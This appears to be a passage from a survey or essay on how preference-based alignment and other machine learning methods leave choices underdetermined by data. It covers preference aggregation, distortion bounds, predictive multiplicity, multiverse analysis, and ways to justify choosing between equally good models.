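A developer who dislikes the Borda count can choose another voting rule, but no rule can use information that the comparisons don't contain. A comparison records which response someone prefers, not how much the difference matters to them. Two populations could therefore both split 60% to 40% in favor of the same response, even if they differ greatly in how much the choice matters to each side.

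| | Gain from the first response for the 60% | Loss from the first response for the 40% | Average gain from giving everyone the first response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The minority cares more | 0.1 | 1 | −0.34 |
| The majority cares more | 1 | 0.1 | 0.56 |

The second response is better on average if the minority cares more, and the first is better if the majority does. Asking another million people the same question would give the same 60 to 40 split.

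The average gain measures *utilitarian welfare*, the average of everyone's utility. It assumes we can put everyone's gains and losses on one scale. Some people would also prefer a different goal, such as protecting whoever is worst off.

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college admissions assistant on feedback from mostly high-income customers. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. This spares the majority a small inconvenience, but low-income students lose information they need to work out how to pay for college.

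### Why people's mistakes do not help

Noisy comparisons can show how large a reward gap is when everyone shares one reward function, but not when they are pooled from people who disagree.

Suppose 25% of people prefer the first response by 4 units of utility and the other 75% prefer the second by 0.67. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the minority chooses the first response 98% of the time and the majority chooses it 34% of the time, which averages to 50%. Giving everyone the first response instead of the second would raise average utility by 0.5. If we swap the two responses, the split is still 50-50, but giving everyone the first response would now lower average utility by 0.5. A population that is indifferent between the responses would also split evenly.

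Let F(g) be the chance that someone chooses the first response when its utility for them is higher by g. Comparisons reveal the average of F(g) over the population, whereas welfare depends on the average of g. As Halpern and colleagues explain, the average of F(g) doesn't determine the average of g unless F is linear, even with unlimited data on two responses. The logistic curve flattens as the gap grows. Doubling a gap from 4 to 8 raises the chance of choosing the better response only from 98.2% to 99.97%, so people with very strong preferences have only slightly more influence than people with fairly strong ones.

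The ambiguity is sometimes harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, except for some unusual distributions, ordinary training ranks responses by average utility if individuals' deviations from that average are independent across responses and have the same distribution for each response. The Pell Grant example breaks this condition because the value of that information varies far more from person to person than the value of most other advice.

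### How much welfare can be lost

Even if the data can't identify the best response, a method may choose a fairly good one. *Distortion* measures how badly the method could do. For every population that fits the comparisons, we divide the highest average utility that any policy could achieve by the average utility that the method achieves. The distortion is the largest of these ratios, so a perfect method has a distortion of 1.

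Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that all utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person follows their own Bradley-Terry model. Here β measures how reliably people choose the response they value more, not the strength of a KL penalty. If each person makes one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

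Nash learning, whose target is a maximal lottery, achieves exactly this figure. For standard training without a limit on KL divergence, Gölz and colleagues prove an upper bound equal to the square of this figure.

| β | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion that any method can guarantee | Upper bound for standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
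| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

The upper bound may be too high, but for large β the true figure for standard training is still at least about β, twice the figure for Nash learning. The problem gets worse when people answer more reliably, because their answers then show less about how much they care.

An example with β = 5 and 100 possible responses shows why no method can do better. About 11% of people value one special response at 1 and all the others at 0. Everyone else values the special response at 0 and the others at 0.05. Every comparison then splits 50-50. The special response has an average utility of 0.11, about 2.5 times that of any other, but the data don't show which response it is, so any method can only guess.

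A limit on KL divergence can make standard training much worse. Gölz and colleagues prove this with three responses, A, B and C. Again with β = 5, suppose 97% of people value A at 0.2, B at 0 and C at 1, while the other 3% value B at 1 and the other two at 0. The average utility of A is 0.19 and that of B is 0.03, and people choose A over B 71% of the time. But if C appears in the comparisons 150 times as often as A or B, the scores of A and B depend almost entirely on how often each beats C, which is 3.2% of the time for A and 3.6% for B.

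If the starting model almost never writes C, the KL limit prevents training from making C common. Training can then effectively choose only between A and B, and standard training chooses B, whose average utility is less than a sixth of A's. In Gölz and colleagues' construction, the ratio of A's average utility to B's grows exponentially with β, and it has no upper limit if the two responses in each comparison are not sampled independently. Nash learning keeps its guarantee because its opponent also stays close to the starting model, so the direct comparison between A and B matters.

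*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney et al., 2026) traces the exponential loss to a mismatch between the responses that people compared and those that the starting model writes. The paper analyses a version of standard training that limits the size of the rewards. Without a mismatch, this version's distortion grows only in proportion to β, as Nash learning's does. With a mismatch, the distortion in a typical case also grows roughly in proportion to B, a limit on the logarithm of how much more or less common a response is in the comparisons than in the starting model's output. Developers can therefore avoid the worst losses by collecting comparisons of the starting model's own responses, though the loss that affects every method remains.

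These results describe worst cases and don't show how much welfare real training loses. They also apply to leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which fits Bradley-Terry scores to users' choices between language models. Gölz and colleagues point out that the top-ranked model could be much less useful on average than another, especially because the site shows new and highly ranked models more often.

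### Groups that cancel out

Pooled comparisons can also hide what people disagree about. Suppose half of a population likes formal responses and the other half dislikes them equally strongly. Every comparison splits evenly, just as it would if people were divided over detail instead. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) gives a general version of this example. A developer who wants to avoid divisive responses can't tell from these comparisons whether to avoid extremes of formality or of detail.

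When groups have conflicting preferences, no amount of pooled data can determine both the groups' sizes and what each group wants. A 2026 position paper, *Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment*, argues that training on pooled data hides this problem because the model still fits the data well. In a simulation with two groups that had opposing preferences about five attributes, the fitted reward model learned weights close to zero, as if nobody cared about them. Its mean squared error was only 0.008 for the whole population but 0.06 to 0.07 within the groups. In a second test, the error within groups rose from 1.08 to 4.32 times the overall error as the groups became more different. The simulations show that a model with a low overall error can still serve both groups badly, but they do not measure how often real groups are this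 opposed.

Siththaranjan and colleagues had already proposed a way to detect some of these conflicts in 2023. They use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects a comparison but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who made it or which instructions they followed. Their method, *distributional preference learning*, gives each response a range of scores instead of a single one. In one version, the range is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s, and the chance that people prefer y to z is

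Φ((μ(y) − μ(z)) / √(s(y)² + s(z)²)),

where Φ converts its input to a probability using the standard bell curve. A statistic called r² gives the share of all variation in scores that comes from differences between the responses' means. A low value suggests that hidden context matters.

They tested the method on an Anthropic dataset in which people had judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data alone and 0.77 for the harmlessness data alone, but 0.53 when they combined the two without giving the model the criterion used for each pair.

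The ranges could also make a reward model more cautious. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. That rate fell to 13% with a version of the new method that scored each response by the bottom 1% of its range. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons also fell, from 68% to 66%.

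This method doesn't recover the missing information. It treats the scores of the two responses as independent, although the same person judges both, so it can't distinguish lasting disagreement from careless answers. If every comparison splits evenly, equal means fit the data perfectly whatever the ranges are, so the method can't show which responses divide people.

### What else developers could ask

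An even split may not reflect a conflict. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) asks when disagreement reflects lasting differences between people and when it comes from forcing them to choose between responses they consider equally good. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) avoided forced choices by asking 20 Malaysians to judge separately whether each response was acceptable. For each of 107 prompts, three of the participants judged three responses. For 79% of the prompts, a majority accepted at least two responses. Because people accepted 65% of responses overall, we would expect about that share by chance, so it is weak evidence of distinct cultural viewpoints. But it shows that picking one winner often discards responses that most people would accept.

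A developer can learn more about lasting differences by asking each person two questions and linking their answers. In the population divided over formality, each person will tend to choose the more formal response both times or the less formal one both times. If people are divided over detail instead, their two answers about formality will match only by coincidence. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person are enough to identify the whole distribution of preferences, given enough people. The developer must record which answers came from the same person, but doesn't need to record anyone's name.

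The proof assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features, that everyone's weights have the same overall size, and that developers can ask about every possible trade-off between features. Under these assumptions, even one comparison per person is enough to identify average welfare, which is an important exception to the general result. Because everyone's weights have the same overall size, someone who cares only slightly about formality must care a lot about something else, such as detail, and would give up very little detail for a more formal response. Asking different people about different trade-offs therefore reveals how much formality matters on average. But the assumption of equal size rules out some people caring more than others about everything.

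Developers can also ask people whether their preference is strong. Ge and colleagues show that one such question per person can identify the whole distribution of preferences, if everyone means the same thing by "strong" and developers can control how much the two responses differ. Many datasets already include such ratings, so the extra effort is small.

Developers could also ask people to pick the best of three replies. Suppose two replies are short and one is long. Half of people prefer short replies, the other half prefer long ones, and nobody cares which short one they get. Every pair splits 50-50, as it would if people's opinions of the three replies were unrelated. But when people choose from all three, the long reply gets 50% of the votes and each short one gets 25%, whereas with unrelated opinions each would get a third.

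*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that, within its model of how people choose, best-of-three choices can identify such correlations but pairwise comparisons can't. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) similarly shows that rankings of three or more responses can identify hidden differences between people when pairwise comparisons can't. However, each person has to read at least one more response, which may be long.

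All these approaches require a training method that uses the extra information. Gölz and colleagues' lower bound still applies to standard training and Nash learning even when each person makes many comparisons, because both methods ignore which answers came from the same person.

### Response times and identities

People tend to decide faster when their preference is stronger. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses this to estimate average preferences from anonymous data, even with only one choice per person. It relies on the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which evidence drifts towards the preferred response, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a boundary at b or −b. The drift speed equals the utility gap between the two responses. With b = 1, someone with a gap of 0.1 takes 1.0 units of time on average,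 and someone with a gap of 3 takes 0.33.

This model reduces to Bradley-Terry when response times are ignored. Echenique and colleagues weight each choice by a function of its response time, so that the weighted average equals the average utility gap. They also estimate the boundary from these times. If a person's utility is a weighted sum of known features, the method's distortion approaches 1 as data accumulate.

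They tested it on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. For comparison, they estimated each person's preferences from that person's own choices and averaged the results. They then estimated this average from anonymous samples of up to 5,000 choices. Estimates that used response times had a cosine similarity of about 0.998 to the average, compared with about 0.993 to 0.994 for estimates from choices alone. The practical gain was small because both were already close to the average, but it was much larger in simulations.

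The method assumes that everyone has the same boundary, meaning they are equally cautious. If they aren't, a careless person who answers quickly will seem to have strong preferences. Comparing two long responses also takes much more reading than comparing two rewards, and reading time is a poor measure of how much someone cares. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for both problems but have not tested the method on comparisons of language model responses. Recording answer times is easy and requires no identifiers, but standard datasets don't yet include them. If annotators knew that fast answers counted for more, they would also have a reason to rush.

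The most direct solution is to record who made each comparison and ask each person for many. If everyone follows their own Bradley-Terry model, a developer can use enough comparisons to estimate each person's utilities up to a constant, then average them. This takes the most effort from each person and offers the least privacy, since a long record of choices could reveal someone's politics or religion. But Echenique and colleagues report that *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that a method without any information about individual annotators cannot both converge on the right answer and use data efficiently.

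A compromise is to record only which group each person belongs to. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) estimates each group's preferences separately, so that developers can decide openly how to combine them. Group labels reveal less about individuals, but they still don't show disagreements within a group.

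## How can a hidden choice be made visible?

Most selection rules take effect without anyone noticing, so finding them requires deliberate checks. These range from a few lines of algebra to thousands of training runs.

### Changes that leave the score the same

The simplest check is to list changes to a solution that don't affect the objective, apply each one, and see which conclusions change. For the two weights, adding 1 to a and subtracting 2 from b leaves the fit perfect but lowers the prediction for (0, 1) by 2. For a reward model trained on comparisons, the developer can add 10 to every score for one prompt and see whether a filter lets different responses through. For a reward learned from behaviour, the developer can apply potential shaping and train an agent on the shaped reward in a slightly altered environment.

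This check gives a definite answer only for exact ties that someone has already worked out. It misses near-ties, and nobody has a complete list of ties for objectives as complicated as those used to train language models.

### Training again

Retraining can reveal ties that nobody has derived. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that changing only the seed made scores vary by about twice the sampling error that papers usually quote. The project had been comparing training recipes after one run of each, which assumes that a second run would give the same score, so some of the differences it had reported were too small to mean anything.

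Some conclusions hold up better than others when a model is retrained. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports four runs of direct preference optimisation on a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters. After 1,000 steps, the margin by which the model favoured preferred responses was 152, 348, 785 or 2,219, depending on the seed. The margin kept growing in all four runs, so the growth seems to come from the method, but the size of the margin after any one run is largely due to chance.

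The source of randomness that a developer varies also matters. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained sets of 100 small networks, varying one source of randomness in each set, either the initial weights, the order of the data, or which neurons were randomly switched off during training. On tabular data, changing the initial weights usually left the fewest networks close to the best accuracy, yet those few often disagreed most about individual cases. The number of good models is therefore a poor guide to how much the choice between them matters. Developers who fine-tune a single pretrained model hold most of the initial weights fixed, so they should try other starting models and penalty strengths as well as other seeds.

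A handful of runs is rarely enough. If 10% of training runs produce some bad behaviour, there is a 73% chance that it won't appear in any of three runs, and it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Apicella and colleagues also checked how well smaller samples estimate the share of networks close to the best. Estimates from 10 networks typically differed from the figure for all 100 by about 14 percentage points, and estimates from 50 differed by about 3.

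### Measuring disagreement

*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) defines two measures of how much the choice of model matters to individuals. *Ambiguity* is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one other good model. *Discrepancy* is the largest share of predictions that could change if we replaced the chosen model with a single other good model. In the paper's example, 100 people fall into four equal groups, and no model of the permitted type can get all four groups right.

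| Group | Correct answer | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No | No | **Yes** |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | **No** | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | **No** | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | No | **Yes** | No | No | No |

Errors are in bold. Each model is correct for 75 of the 100 people, and any two models disagree on 50 of them, so the discrepancy is 50%. Nobody gets the same answer from all four models, so the ambiguity is 100%.

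Both measures depend on how researchers define "equally good". *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) found that they vary considerably with the choice of performance metric. They also depend on the test inputs. The two-weight models agree on every multiple of (2, 1), so only other inputs can distinguish them. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) formalizes this by looking for the smallest change to an observed situation that makes two candidates disagree.

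An average over many inputs can hide differences between models' predictions on rare ones. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that the predictions of models trained from different seeds converged sooner and more reliably for common words than for rare ones. Late in training, the larger models' predictions grew more alike again, but the smaller models' did not.

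Some differences between solutions don't appear in behaviour. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, trained several policies to copy the same expert. They confirmed that some of the policies behaved identically, using software that works out every situation a policy can reach. Those policies still relied on different features of their surroundings, which a behavioural test in the original environment would not have revealed. A combination of them could cope better with a changed environment than a single one.

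### Searching for models that differ

Researchers can search for a different model directly instead of waiting for retraining to produce one. For each person in a dataset, Marx and colleagues find the most accurate linear model that reverses that person's prediction. If that model's error is within one percentage point of the lowest possible, the person's prediction depends on the choice of model.

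They applied this to records of 5,380 US defendants, where the task was to predict who would be rearrested. The ambiguity was 44% and the discrepancy 17%. They then tried a more common check on the same data, fitting 1,100 models with different penalties on the weights. The ambiguity was only 10% and the discrepancy 7%, because these models covered only a small part of the set of good models. Marx and colleagues conclude that such checks can show that a problem exists but can't rule one out. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) points out that any estimate from a sample of good models is an underestimate.

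A complete search is practical only for simple models, such as small decision trees. For neural networks, *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) lists other ways to search, such as altering the trained weights.

In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) trained several networks at once and penalised them for responding to the same parts of the input. Each training image combined four small pictures (a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle), any of which was enough to predict the label. A network trained the ordinary way used only the digit. It was almost always right when the digit matched the label, but did no better than chance when only one of the other pictures did. The researchers also trained eight networks to differ and then fine-tuned them. The best of these for each of the other three pictures reached 91%, 81% and 67% accuracy,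 about as high as networks trained for that picture alone.

The method needed a second penalty to keep the networks sensitive to realistic changes in an image. Without it, the networks satisfied the first penalty by relying on isolated pixels. Both penalties are regularizers themselves, so they influence which alternatives the method finds.

### When every run agrees

Teney and colleagues also worked with images of tissue that might contain tumours. They kept a pretrained network's features fixed and retrained only the final classifier. With six seeds, accuracy on images from a new hospital was 68.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. The data allowed other classifiers that changing the seed did not reveal. When the researchers trained 12 classifiers to differ from one another, the best reached about 82% on the same images. Other researchers had trained whole networks from scratch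 on this dataset, and their accuracy varied widely with the seed.

The original runs agreed because they shared features and a tendency in training. Agreement between different developers' models can have a similar cause. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two language models are both wrong, they often give the same answer, and that this is more common among more accurate models. According to *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), language models that judge responses are about as correlated across providers as within one. *Hidden Clones* (2026) estimates that 17 models for images and text have the statistical power of fewer than three independent voters. A report of agreement should therefore state what varied between the runs or models.

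### Running every defensible analysis

Training is only one source of hidden choices. Researchers also decide how to clean the data, where to set thresholds and how to measure success. *Multiverse analysis*, which comes from psychology, repeats a study with every defensible combination of these choices. Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, describe four steps:

1. List the decisions that could have gone differently.
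2. Find legitimate alternatives for each.
3. Combine them and remove the combinations that make no sense.
4. Run the analysis for each remaining combination.

Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, applied this to models that predict which low-income Americans have public health insurance. They tested 61,440 combinations of nine decisions, including how to group ages, which type of model to use and whether to leave out race. For each combination, they measured unfairness by how much the model's rate of correct or false positive predictions differed between racial groups, on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1.

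The results covered the whole scale. Unfairness had only a weak correlation with accuracy, so choosing the more accurate model would not have reliably reduced unfairness. Few people would think about the most influential decision, which was whether to balance the training and test sets by race, insurance status, both or neither. It explained 38% of the variation in unfairness by itself and another 31% in combination with the threshold for a positive prediction. Repeating the whole analysis with five seeds gave very similar results.

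The full range of fairness scores is partly misleading because some combinations produced useless models, and a model that gives everyone the same answer gets a perfect fairness score. But most of the models performed about equally well on a standard measure, and their fairness still varied widely.

Simson and colleagues then kept each model fixed and varied its evaluation in 28 ways, such as testing it only on people in Los Angeles or treating all minorities as one group. For 95% of the models, the unfairness score moved by at least 0.9. One fairly typical model scored 0.64 under the main evaluation and a perfect 0 under another, so a developer could make it look fair without changing the model.

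A multiverse can also support a finding. Linde and colleagues reanalysed a study that had found more news coverage of China in countries that trade more with it. All 144 of their combinations gave a positive estimate, although some were too uncertain to exclude zero.

The number of combinations grows quickly. For an experiment on a language model, a dozen prompt wordings, three models and five settings for the randomness of responses already make 180, before any retraining. Random sampling can help. In Simson and colleagues' case, 1% of the combinations was enough to identify the most important decisions, but that is still more than 600 training runs, far too many for a large language model. Linde and colleagues therefore recommend testing a few important decisions and registering them in advance, because researchers can also influence the result by choosing which decisions to vary. *Agentic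 Path Maps* (2026) also warns that a large number of alternatives, or poorly justified ones, can hide a real effect.

### Reporting more than one answer

Once researchers have several good models, they can report how much the models agree instead of presenting one model's answer as the only one. For example, Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied RisCanvi, a scoring tool that prison staff in Catalonia have used since 2009 to help judge whether prisoners will reoffend. They used records of about 17,500 releases to build 78 alternative scoring systems with similar accuracy and similar differences in error rates between groups.

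The systems gave very different weights to the same facts about a prisoner, but two systems picked at random agreed on 91% of the people in the test set. By Singh and Castillo's formula, 78 models that are each right 65% of the time could agree as little as 54% of the time. The systems mostly made mistakes about the same people and disagreed mainly about people close to the threshold.

The same results look less reassuring when measured by ambiguity, because about 30% of people got a different prediction from at least one system. That figure can't be compared directly with Marx and colleagues' 44%, because Singh and Castillo tested only a sample of models, and adding more could raise the share of people affected but not lower it. They also required every system to lower a prisoner's risk score for progress in rehabilitation, which may have excluded some models that would have disagreed.

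Singh and Castillo suggest giving each prisoner the lowest risk score from any of the systems. Compared with the original single scoring systems, this reduced the share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled as reoffenders from 43% to 28%, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17% to 31%. Taking the lowest score is still a selection rule, but prisoners and courts can see and challenge it.

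Developers can also keep several models until they have the data to choose between them. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) trains one network with several outputs that all fit the labelled data but differ on unlabelled inputs. *Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (2024) similarly keeps several reward models and uses a few labelled examples from the intended use to decide how much weight each gets. In the tumour study, fewer than 1,000 labelled images from the new hospital would have been enough to pick the best classifier. For rewards learned from behaviour, the feasible reward set serves the same purpose. In every case, the reported range covers only the alternatives considered.

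### What researchers disclose

Alignment papers differ in how much they disclose. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* gives the starting model, the optimiser, the learning rate, the penalty strength (0.1) and the result for each seed. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) repeats part of its study with three seeds. Across those seeds, the typical standard deviation of a score for agreement with the Democratic Party ranged from 0.012 to 0.076, depending on the model and the training method, so a seed check on one method may not apply to another.

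*SHARD* (2026), which presents a method for making models both safe and helpful, discloses that retraining every model with several seeds would have cost too much. The researchers instead sampled five responses to each prompt from the same trained model, and they acknowledge that this does not replace retraining. The disclosure is useful even though the test is missing.

A list of settings is not enough. Someone who reads that the penalty strength was 0.1 still doesn't know which of the starting model's behaviours the penalty preserved, and few readers of "we trained on pooled comparisons" will realise that this approximates a Borda count.

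Undisclosed choices also leave room for manipulation. Cavus (2026), in *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?*, studied *calibration*, a routine adjustment that brings a model's predicted probabilities closer to how often the predicted events occur. Across nine credit datasets, calibration sometimes increased agreement between equally good models and sometimes reduced it. Cavus warns that a lender could choose the adjustment that changes particular applicants' results and still pass an audit of overall performance. Declaring choices before seeing the results would make this harder. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists the choices to declare, from the model and the prompt to how researchers process the responses.

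### A template for disclosure

A short statement could cover the main points. The example uses the largest summary-scoring models from Eisenstein and colleagues' study of reward model seeds.

| Question | Example |
|---|---|
| What do the data fix? | Differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt, for responses like those that people compared |
| What do they leave open? | A constant for each prompt, and the scores of unusual responses, such as very long summaries |
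| What made the choice? | The pretrained model and its seed, the fine-tuning seed, a centring penalty of 0.01, and the pooling of all annotators' comparisons |
| Which conclusions change under another choice? | Accuracy hardly changes, but with a different pretraining seed, the model picks a different best response out of 16 about 60% of the time |

The last answer should also state which alternatives the developers tried and how many runs they made. If they tried none, they should write "not tested", because readers could mistake a blank for a finding that nothing changes.

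## What could justify choosing one solution over another?

A developer can disclose a selection rule without having a good reason for it. When several solutions fit the data equally well, the reason for choosing one has to come from something other than the data. Possible answers range from denying that there is a choice to letting the affected people vote.

### When every solution gives the same answer

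Choosing one solution over another needs no justification if the solutions agree on everything that matters for the intended use. In Skalse and colleagues' terms, the ambiguity is then within the use's ambiguity tolerance. For example, someone who needs predictions only for multiples of (2, 1) can use any weights that fit.

Solutions that agree in one use may disagree when the use changes. For example, a company may start using a reward model's scores to filter responses instead of ranking them, or someone may rewire a robot's controls. People may not notice the disagreement because they were right not to worry about the choice originally. Developers can state which uses the agreement covers, but this helps only if someone checks before each new use.

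### Simplicity and past success

Many regularizers favour simple solutions, but what counts as simple depends on the language or units, as the "grue" and half-metre examples showed. The simplest account of a person's behaviour may also get what they want backwards.

The *no-free-lunch theorems* raise another objection. In *Values in Machine Learning*, Sterkenburg defends the version in which every learning algorithm will probably do badly on some possible source of data. Suppose the correct answer to nine of ten possible inputs is "yes", and a learner that prefers simple rules predicts "yes" for the tenth. If the tenth answer is "no", a learner with the opposite preference does better. Under David Wolpert's stronger original theorem, all learners do equally well on average. Sterkenburg objects that this theorem treats all possible worlds as equally likely, which amounts to assuming that nothing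 can be learned.

Statistical learning theory offers a partial reply. Suppose a developer lists N classifiers before seeing any data, then picks the one that makes the fewest errors on n random examples. With at least 95% probability, its error rate on new examples from the same source is higher than that of the best classifier on the list by no more than

2√(ln(40N) / 2n).

With 1,000 examples, this limit is 0.13 for 100 classifiers and 0.19 for a million. For a list of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ classifiers, enough to label 1,000 inputs in every possible way, the limit is above 1, so it guarantees nothing. Sterkenburg concludes that simplicity matters here as a condition for guaranteeing accuracy, not as a virtue in itself. He also notes that very complex neural networks often generalise well for reasons theorists don't yet understand.

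This guarantee can justify a short list, but it can't break an exact tie, because it covers only new examples from the same source, and tied solutions do equally well on those. It also depends on the list's length, not its contents, so 100 "grue"-like classifiers get the same guarantee as 100 natural ones.

Developers need knowledge of the subject to choose between equally good solutions. Sterkenburg gives the example of a network that Yann LeCun and colleagues built in 1989 to read handwritten digits. They expected a detector that was useful in one part of an image to be useful in others, so they made the network apply the same detectors across the whole image. Networks of this kind later became standard in image recognition. Training can also produce useful biases, such as the tuned activation functions that helped small language models.

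A record of success justifies a choice better than simplicity in the abstract, but only for similar tasks. LeCun's network made mistakes on handwriting styles missing from its training data, and the tuned activation functions did not always help on other kinds of text. Such a record is also harder to build for inferred rewards, because researchers seldom have a correct answer to check them against.

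### Tests outside the training data

Developers can also choose the solution that does best on inputs unlike the training data. In the tumour study, for example, labelled images from the new hospital could have settled the choice. But a different classifier might do best at a third hospital, so which solution they choose depends on which tests they use.

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, show that good results on known tests are not enough. They imagine a court that judges a lending model's accuracy on the lender's old data and its fairness on recent applicants. If no two applicants are identical, someone can write a rule that approves exactly those people in the old data who repaid, plus every recent applicant. The rule is perfectly accurate on the old data and treats all groups of recent applicants equally, but no lender could use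 it. Laufer and colleagues conclude that courts also need a standard of reasonableness that considers the proposed model's complexity, so the appeal to tests depends partly on simplicity.

Keeping the tests secret until the model is final prevents this trick. But some test results are never available. A lender, for example, finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. A model can also pass every graded test by correctly predicting what its grader wants. The best defence of this approach is that people can debate the tests and agree on them in advance, which they can't sensibly do with a random seed.

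### The best worst case

A cautious developer might choose the action that does least badly under the worst reward function that fits. This rule has two standard versions. Under *maximin*, the developer chooses the action with the highest minimum payoff. Under *minimax regret*, the developer compares each action with the best one available under the same reward function, and chooses the action whose largest shortfall, or regret, is smallest.

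Suppose a warehouse robot's training data fit two reward functions, one in which collisions are minor and one in which they are serious.

| Action | Payoff if collisions are minor | Payoff if collisions are serious | Lowest payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive fast | 10 | −4 | −4 | 4 |
| Drive slowly | 7 | −1 | −1 | **3** |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | **0** | 10 |

Maximin chooses waiting, which never has a negative payoff. Minimax regret chooses driving slowly, because waiting could mean missing a payoff of 10.

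Both choices depend on which reward functions the developer allows. The next table adds a third reward function to the original two. The payoffs in brackets are for driving fast, driving slowly and waiting.

| Reward functions admitted | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| The original two | Wait | Drive slowly |
| The original two, plus one in which collisions are disastrous (−40, −12, 0) | Wait | Wait |
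| The original two, plus one in which delays do harm (5, 2, −5) | Drive slowly | Drive slowly |

Maximin also depends on the zero point of each reward function. Adding 5 to all three payoffs in the "serious" column would not affect any comparison between the actions, but it would make maximin choose driving slowly. Such constants don't affect minimax regret, but it can depend on actions that nobody would take. If the robot could also drive recklessly, with payoffs of 16 and −20, the largest regret would be 20 for driving recklessly, 9 for driving slowly and 6 for driving fast. Minimax regret would therefore switch from driving slowly to driving fast.

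The main objection to both rules is that they ignore how likely each reward function is. If we maximise the average payoff instead, driving fast is best when the probability that collisions are serious is below 50%, driving slowly is best between 50% and 87.5%, and waiting is best above that. Defenders of the cautious rules can reply that the data don't determine this probability, because both reward functions fit equally well, so it would have to come from a prior, which is another selection rule. This reply is most convincing when mistakes are irreversible and people agree on the list of possibilities. If the list is unlimited, any action could be disastrous and neither rule helps us choose.

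### A vote or a lottery

A fair procedure might justify a choice when nothing about the solutions does. The affected people could vote, or the developer could draw lots. People who dislike the result might still accept it because they accept the procedure.

However, a procedure involves choices too, because someone has to decide who votes, on which options and by which rule. With the same five voters, red won under the Borda count and blue won under a maximal lottery. One reply is that the procedure is harder to rig if people settle these questions before they know which solution each rule would favour. Drawing lots avoids the need for a voting rule, but it makes sense only if the options are about equally good. It would be reckless to draw lots between a safe model and a dangerous one, even though the draw would be impartial.

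### Does an arbitrary choice wrong anyone?

Someone rejected by one model may feel wronged if an equally accurate model would have accepted them. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) argue that a single arbitrary decision usually wrongs nobody. They focus on lenders and employers, and call a decision arbitrary if the decision-maker's own evidence suggests that it won't serve the decision-maker's aims. A borrower who complains about such a decision is in effect claiming that lenders have a duty to do what is good for themselves, and Creel and Hellman see no reason to believe they do. They make exceptions where other rights apply, as in criminal justice or when an employer has promised to use certain criteria. Rejecting someone because of their race is also wrong, but for reasons other than arbitrariness.

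Creel and Hellman reach a different conclusion when many employers use the same model, or different models trained on the same data. The same people may then be unable to find work anywhere. Creel and Hellman consider this exclusion a moral problem whether or not the model is arbitrary, and think it may be unjustified even if the model serves the employers' aims.

One remedy is to pick a model at random for each decision. Suppose two models are equally accurate, but one wrongly rejects Alice and the other wrongly rejects Juan. If 20 employers all use the second model, all 20 reject Juan. If each employer picks one of the two at random, the chance that all 20 reject him is about one in a million. The employers lose no accuracy, and Alice and Juan share the risk of being wrongly rejected.

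Picking a model at random helps only if the good models make different mistakes. *Allocation Multiplicity*, which Creel co-wrote, simulated a hospital choosing patients for a care programme. The researchers generated good models in four ways, such as retraining on different samples of the data. Depending on the method, between 10% and 30% of qualified patients were not selected by any model, so a random pick would not help them. Any two models gave a patient the same result about 95% of the time. Among all possible selections with the same number of qualified patients, two selections would agree only about 75% of the time, but finding those selections requires knowing in advance who will fall ill.

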